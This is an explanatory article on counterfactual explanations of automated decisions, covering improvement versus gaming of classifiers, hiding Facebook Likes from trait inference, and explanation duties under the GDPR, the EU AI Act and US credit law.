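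Advice that would help someone get a loan can also be bad for them overall. For example, someone who needs a new job for its health insurance shouldn't stay in their old one to improve their credit score. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) goes further and examines how the outcome on offer became something to pursue.

The remaining assumptions concern the model. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant who waits too long could overshoot that range. Advice on qualifying for a high-interest loan may also not help an applicant get a low-interest one, and the lender chooses which loan the advice is about. Finally, retraining can invalidate the advice, as the section on checking showed. Wachter and colleagues therefore propose that lenders treat a counterfactual as a promise and honour it even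 if the model has changed.

### Improving or only scoring better

That proposal assumes the lender would want to approve the people who follow its advice. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, distinguish *improvement*, which changes the outcome being predicted, from *gaming*, which changes only the prediction. Their example is a company that screens programmers partly by their contributions to open-source software. If contributing makes people better programmers, applicants who contribute more will improve. If good programmers simply tend to contribute, the extra contributions will raise applicants' scores without making them better programmers.

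König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, tested how often advice leads to improvement. They simulated several datasets with known causes and effects, including one where a model predicts programming skill from education, experience and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In that dataset, both ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse recommended only changes to the GitHub profile, such as posting more updates. In the simulations where people could easily game the model, almost nobody who followed either method's advice improved.

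König and colleagues' own method recommends the easiest action that is likely to make the person qualified, such as getting a degree or work experience. This advice takes more effort to follow than that of the other two methods, but it still worked on nearly all other models trained on the same data, while theirs often didn't. The main limitation is that the researchers gave their method the correct causal structure, which is rarely available outside a simulation.

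Improvement also makes acceptance likely if the model stays accurate. Let γ be the probability that a person is qualified after following the advice, η the probability that the model accepts them, and *t* the threshold. An accurate model gives such people an average score of γ. Those it accepts score at most 1, and those it rejects score at most *t*, so

$$\gamma \le \eta + (1 - \eta)\,t, \quad \text{and therefore} \quad \eta \ge \frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}$$

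With γ at 95 percent and a threshold of 50 percent, the model accepts at least 90 percent of them.

Gaming the model can stop working once many people do it. Suppose 100 applicants have busy GitHub profiles and 80 of them are qualified. A model that invites anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of being qualified invites them all. Another 100 applicants, only 10 of them qualified, are told to look busier, so they install a tool that posts updates automatically. Now 90 of the 200 busy profiles, or 45 percent, belong to qualified people. A model retrained on these data would reject everyone with a busy profile, including the 80 qualified applicants whose profiles were already busy.

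*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) analyses this effect mathematically and finds that advice can undermine itself when it depends on the effects of being qualified or changes them. In the paper's experiments, ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse often failed in this way, while advice aimed at improvement kept working across a wide range of simulated settings. A promise to honour the old advice would protect applicants, but the 2022 paper objects that it would also commit the lender or employer to decisions it knows are wrong. Another option is to detect cheating as well as give advice, which can lead people to improve in the theoretical model of *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025).

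Behavioural data make gaming easy because they mostly record signs of the quality being assessed, not its causes. Careful people may like pages about budgeting, but liking those pages doesn't reduce anyone's debt. If a credit model uses only Likes, a search can find which Likes to add or withdraw, but probably nothing that would make the person more likely to repay. Texts have the same weakness. König and colleagues mention CV keywords that correlate with being qualified, although adding them doesn't make anyone better at the job.

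The spending example mixes the two kinds of change. Paying off a card plausibly lowers the risk of default, but a month of higher spending probably doesn't, and the table doesn't show which is which. Leaving out every feature that is only a sign wouldn't necessarily help, because such features can be very useful for prediction. Miller and colleagues show that a model that uses only signs can even encourage improvement, if changing a sign together with its cause is easier than faking the sign alone. They also prove that designing a model to reward improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes what.

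None of these recourse studies tested a text classifier or a list of Likes, so their exact figures say little about such models.

### Hiding actions from a model

For many predictions from behaviour, improvement makes no sense. A man who doesn't want a platform to infer that he is gay wants to change the prediction, not his sexuality. This is gaming by Miller and colleagues' definition, but they cite researchers who argue that people can have a legitimate claim to this kind of control.

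Chen, Fraiberger and colleagues (2016), in *Enhancing Transparency and Control when Drawing Data-Driven Inferences about Individuals*, propose that platforms offer a "cloaking device". It would show users a counterfactual explanation, the set of Likes that led to an inference, and let them hide those Likes from the model.

To find out how much people would have to hide, Chen and colleagues used data on 164,883 American Facebook users and models of 23 traits. They imagined an advertiser who targets the 10 percent of users with the highest scores for a trait. For each targeted user, they removed the most influential Likes first, until the score fell below the cutoff. The table gives the average number of Likes removed. The first three columns are for logistic regression on 100 combined features, and the last is for naive Bayes, a simpler model.

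| Inferred trait | All targeted users | Inference correct | Inference wrong | All targeted users, naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gay | 5.7 | 10.9 | 3.2 | 17.8 |
| Muslim | 11.7 | 27.8 | 2.9 | 31.1 |
| Single | 13.7 | 15.5 | 7.9 | 101.7 |
| Female | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 320.7 |
| Average of 23 traits | 7.5 | 9.9 | 5.6 | 50.6 |

Users had hundreds of Likes, so hiding seven or eight usually meant hiding 2 to 3 percent of them. For 20 of the 23 traits, correct inferences were harder to hide than incorrect ones, which is a disadvantage for people who want to keep a trait they have private.

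Naive Bayes makes hiding much harder because it treats every Like as independent evidence. If someone likes a band, its singer and its latest album, the model counts the same taste three times, and the user has to hide all three. A company could make cloaking harder by switching to Naive Bayes, though its predictions would be slightly less accurate. The figures are also for one user hiding Likes while nobody else does. If the advertiser always targets the top 10 percent and many people hide their Likes, the cutoff falls, and some of them may have to hide more.

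### New behaviour and hidden groups

A user who hides a few Likes can still like similar pages later, so Goethals and colleagues tested how long the protection lasts. They used data from the same Facebook project and assumed an advertiser who targets the top 5 percent. They first removed half of each user's Likes at random and found which of the remaining Likes the user would have to hide. The average number ranged from two for the inference "lesbian" to eight for "male". They then gradually restored the removed half to simulate the user liking new pages.

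The protection wore off quickly as users gained Likes. Of the users who had hidden the inference "male", 57.6 percent were still protected after gaining 10 percent more Likes, and only 21.5 percent after their Likes had doubled. More than 80 percent of those who had hidden the inference "Republican" became targets again. Hiding enough Likes to fall out of the top 10 percent, rather than the top 5 percent, helped at first, but this effect also faded.

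Hiding whole groups of related pages worked much better, because it also covers pages the user hasn't liked yet. Goethals and colleagues automatically sorted the pages into 50 groups, the metafeatures described earlier. When users hid every group that contained a page from their explanation, 86.6 percent were still not classified as "male" after their Likes had doubled. Hiding pages by Facebook's own categories protected users less well and hid more pages on average.

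For example, the model predicts that a user called John is a Republican. He starts with 88 Likes and a score of 0.161, above the cutoff of 0.148. Hiding his Likes for "Conservative" and the restaurant chain Chick-fil-A lowers the score to 0.140. After his Likes have roughly doubled, the score is 0.225 and the new cutoff is 0.194, so he is a target again. If he had hidden the two groups containing those pages, his later score would have been 0.126.

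The simulation's data have no dates, so a random half of a person's Likes stands in for the future. But real tastes change, and someone who has hidden their politics may start to behave differently. The percentages therefore suggest that hiding groups of Likes works for longer than hiding single Likes, but they are weaker evidence of how long either would work.

Hiding groups of Likes also removes more information that a user may want a platform to have. One of John's groups is about right-wing politics, and the other is about Christianity and includes several Christian bands. Hiding both removes 16 of his first 88 Likes, and a music service using the same data would have less information about what he listens to.

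To estimate what users lose by hiding Likes, Goethals and colleagues checked how well models could still predict the five main personality traits from the remaining Likes. Hiding groups of Likes reduced accuracy more than hiding single Likes did, and hiding gender had the largest effect. Most of the losses were fairly small, but the researchers say they can't tell how much a small loss would matter to users. Personality predictions are also a crude substitute for recommendations, so the test could completely miss a decline in John's music suggestions.

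Cloaking depends on the platform's cooperation. Chen and colleagues describe a Facebook feature from 2014, "Why am I seeing this ad?", which partly explained why a user saw an advert. They also describe settings that let users hide categories of information from advertisers' targeting. They wanted platforms to show which data had actually led to the advert. In 2022 Facebook stopped advertisers from targeting people explicitly by sensitive traits, but Goethals and colleagues report that it kept the category "Spanish Language" when it removed "Hispanic Culture". Banning the obvious pages doesn't stop a model from inferring a sensitive trait either. In earlier research they cite, fewer than 5 percent of the users predicted to be gay had liked an explicitly gay page.

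Users can withdraw Likes without the platform's help, but they have to guess which ones matter. On a music service they can't even do that, because listening creates the record, and the only sure way to keep a song out of the record is not to play it.

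## Meeting legal duties to explain a decision

A lender that refuses a loan often has a legal duty to explain the refusal, whereas a company that predicts gender from film lists can usually decide for itself whether to explain its predictions. Depending on the law, the lender may have to give its reasons, describe its procedure or show the data it used. A counterfactual gives one kind of reason, so it meets some of these duties better than others.

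### Explaining a decision without opening the model

Wachter and colleagues made their legal case for counterfactuals in 2017, before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. They saw four obstacles to a right to explanation. First, they thought the GDPR didn't contain a binding right of this kind. Second, even if it did, the right would cover only unfavourable decisions that a machine made alone and that had legal or similarly serious effects. Third, complex models are hard to explain. Fourth, companies want to protect their trade secrets and stop people from gaming the system.

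Counterfactuals avoid the last two obstacles by changing what counts as an explanation. Earlier proposals tried to convey a model's internal logic, which can involve millions of variables. A counterfactual only describes how the decision depended on facts outside the model, such as the applicant's income. Wachter and colleagues wanted companies to offer counterfactuals for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, including those made partly by a person. They hoped this would help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one next time.

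The argument that counterfactuals help people contest decisions is the weakest of the three. Suppose a lender's records wrongly show a missed payment, but the counterfactual it sends mentions only income. The applicant learns what income would have changed the decision, but has to see the data to find the error.

### The refused phone contract

The EU's highest court considered what the GDPR requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency objected that the logic was a trade secret, but in 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR by telling CK little more than that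 it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

The city of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough, although the agency had disclosed nothing more. CK went to court again. The information she had received showed a very good credit standing, which didn't fit the refusal. An expert appointed by the Vienna court said that the agency should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required.

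Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Court held that this is "a genuine right to an explanation", which supersedes the 2017 view of Wachter and colleagues that the GDPR contained no such right. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because few people could follow either. The explanation must also let people understand which of their personal data the company used.

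In paragraph 62, the Court comes close to describing a counterfactual. It says that for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court "could, inter alia, find" that an explanation is clear enough if it shows her "the extent to which a variation in the personal data" would have changed the result.

The ruling is encouraging for anyone who produces counterfactuals, but it doesn't establish that they always satisfy the GDPR. The Court mentioned this kind of information as one possibility and left the decision to the Vienna court. The word "extent" also suggests that a company should say how much would have had to change. A counterfactual that raises someone's income by far more than necessary gives little information about that. For purchases or Likes, the equivalent of stating the extent is to give irreducible sets of actions.

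Because a company must explain what it actually did, it cannot rely on a counterfactual made for a simplified copy of the model, or on one that a language model wrote and nobody tested. Either may be false for the model that made the decision. A more basic mistake is to explain the wrong result. The agency had shown CK a good credit rating, and a counterfactual for that rating would not have explained the bad one, which was the explanation she needed. The Court said that the agency must explain any difference between the two ratings.

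The Court treats checking the data for errors as a separate matter, covered by the right to see one's personal data. That right includes a credit profile the agency produced itself. A lender that sends a counterfactual must therefore still show applicants their data if they ask.

### Trade secrets and other people's data

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company claiming its model is a trade secret must still give the supposedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and determines how much the affected person may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake conflicts with the GDPR, because it fixes the outcome before anyone weighs those interests.

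The same procedure applies to other people's data. The expert had wanted the agency to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the agency's account. The agency would now have to show such a list to the authority or court first.

Counterfactuals make these conflicts less likely. A sentence about CK's own data doesn't reveal the formula or anyone else's score, and an authority with access to the model can run it to test the sentence. But some methods return the nearest real case from the training data, which may be another customer's record, and some methods for recommenders change other users' links.

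### Which decisions the GDPR covers

These duties apply to decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A prediction of Sam's gender that only selects an advert probably doesn't qualify.

The EU is considering changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations over the final text come next, so the existing rules on automated decisions still apply. Any change to Article 22, which defines these decisions, could also change who has a right to an explanation, because Article 15(1)(h) refers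 to Article 22.

White also reports that the governments want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. This matters for behavioural data, which companies often store under a code instead of a name.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right to an explanation. People can ask the organisation that used an AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right covers most of the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, including assessing creditworthiness and screening job applicants. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

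It mainly adds coverage of decisions in which a person has the final say. A counterfactual explains these decisions less completely, because it shows what would have changed the model's output but not what the person would have done. Suppose a loan officer approves a third of the applications that the model recommends refusing. An applicant needs to know that the officer can overrule the model, and what else the officer considered.

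It is less clear whether anyone can use this right yet. The Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. Shortly before then, the EU passed the AI Omnibus, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter and the Omnibus doesn't amend it, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives the same general starting date but doesn't discuss Article 86.

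The right may have little effect before December 2027, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those the EU postponed. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which the Omnibus left in place. But the amended Article 111 exempts the operators of high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules begin to apply, unless the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this exempts every credit model that a private lender uses today. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

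A lender planning a new credit model for 2028 should expect Article 86 of the EU AI Act to apply and record how its staff use the model's output. An applicant refused credit in 2026 has a stronger claim under the GDPR than under Article 86, provided the decision was fully automated.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American law requires less explanation but more specific reasons. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that takes *adverse action*, such as refusing credit, closing an account or cutting one customer's credit limit, must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender considered or scored. The lender must name the real factor even if its connection with repaying a loan isn't obvious, but doesn't have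 to explain that connection.

A counterfactual can supply such reasons, but the smallest set of changes won't necessarily contain the most important ones. For credit scoring, the commentary describes methods that select the factors on which an applicant's points fell furthest below an average. It also accepts other methods that produce substantially similar results. A lender that takes its reasons from a counterfactual search should therefore compare them with the reasons selected by one of the described methods.

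In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator in this field, explained how these rules apply to AI. Many lenders use a sample form with a checklist of common reasons. The CFPB said lenders can't just tick the nearest reason if it isn't the real one. For example, if a model refused someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason.

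The circular also discusses behavioural data, such as where customers shop and what they buy. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of this data, "purchasing history" is probably too vague a reason. The lender would probably have to give details such as the type of shop, its location or the kind of goods. As a precedent, the CFPB cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had restricted credit for customers who used businesses such as pawnshops and nightclubs.

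Legal duties to explain a decision affect the choice of unit for a counterfactual. "Leisure spending" may be easier to read than a list of shops, but it would probably be too broad if spending at nightclubs affected the model's output and spending at cinemas did not.

The CFPB has since withdrawn this guidance. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) lists the 2023 circular among the documents withdrawn on 12 May 2025. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists an earlier circular, which said that complex algorithms don't excuse lenders from giving reasons. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final, but the CFPB now marks the 2023 circular as archived on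 its website.

Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, because the Act and Regulation B require it. According to a summary by the National Consumer Law Center, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB didn't dispute the content of the guidance it withdrew. The bureau's examples about professions and purchasing history are no longer official guidance, but they are still a sensible reading of the rules. Regulation B's appendix also contains the warning against ticking the nearest reason.

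A new version of Regulation B took effect on 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists three changes, none of which concerns these notices. One removes the "effects test", under which a lending practice could count as discrimination because it harmed one group more than others. If a model penalises purchases in certain neighbourhoods, an applicant may learn this from the notice, but an unequal effect on ethnic groups would no longer be enough to violate Regulation B.

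Two other American laws require different information. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also covers employers, landlords and insurers. When they rely on a credit score from a consumer report, they generally have to name up to four key factors that lowered it. Under Colorado's law, from 1 January 2027, banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used in refusing them and let them correct mistakes, according to Crosman (2026) in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*.

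### One refusal under each rule

A hypothetical lender uses a model that adds up risk points from an applicant's income, debts and last 12 months of card payments, and refuses anyone with 50 points or more. One applicant has 60 points, including 8 for payments to pawnshops, 7 for payments to nightclubs and 6 for cash advances. Few other applicants have any of these, so the three items rank in the same order when the applicant's points are compared with the average applicant's.

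The lender writes: "Without your nightclub payments and cash advances, we would have approved your application." Removing both brings the score down to 47, and removing any one of the three kinds of payment alone isn't enough for approval, so the explanation is valid, irreducible and minimum-size. The table shows how well the explanation meets each rule.

| Rule | What the sentence provides | What is missing |
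|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | One change in the data that would have led to approval | Which other data the model used, and how it used them |
| AI Act, Article 86, once it covers the model | Two elements of the decision | The model's role, and whether an employee reviewed the result |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Two specific reasons | Pawnshop payments, which counted most |
| Colorado's law | Two of the items used | All the other data, and a way to correct them |

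The American gap is the most serious because the sentence leaves out the main reason for the refusal. The lender may have picked this pair to avoid mentioning pawnshops, or its program may have returned the pair by chance.

A better letter would say that no employee reviewed the model's decision, and that the model added up points for income, debts and a year of card payments. It would add that payments to pawnshops counted most among the card payments, followed by nightclubs and cash advances, and that removing any two of the three would have led to approval but removing one would not. This would probably satisfy the American duty to give reasons, as long as neither income nor debts counted more heavily against the applicant. The letter is also close to what the EU court described. In Colorado, the bank would still have to provide the data itself.
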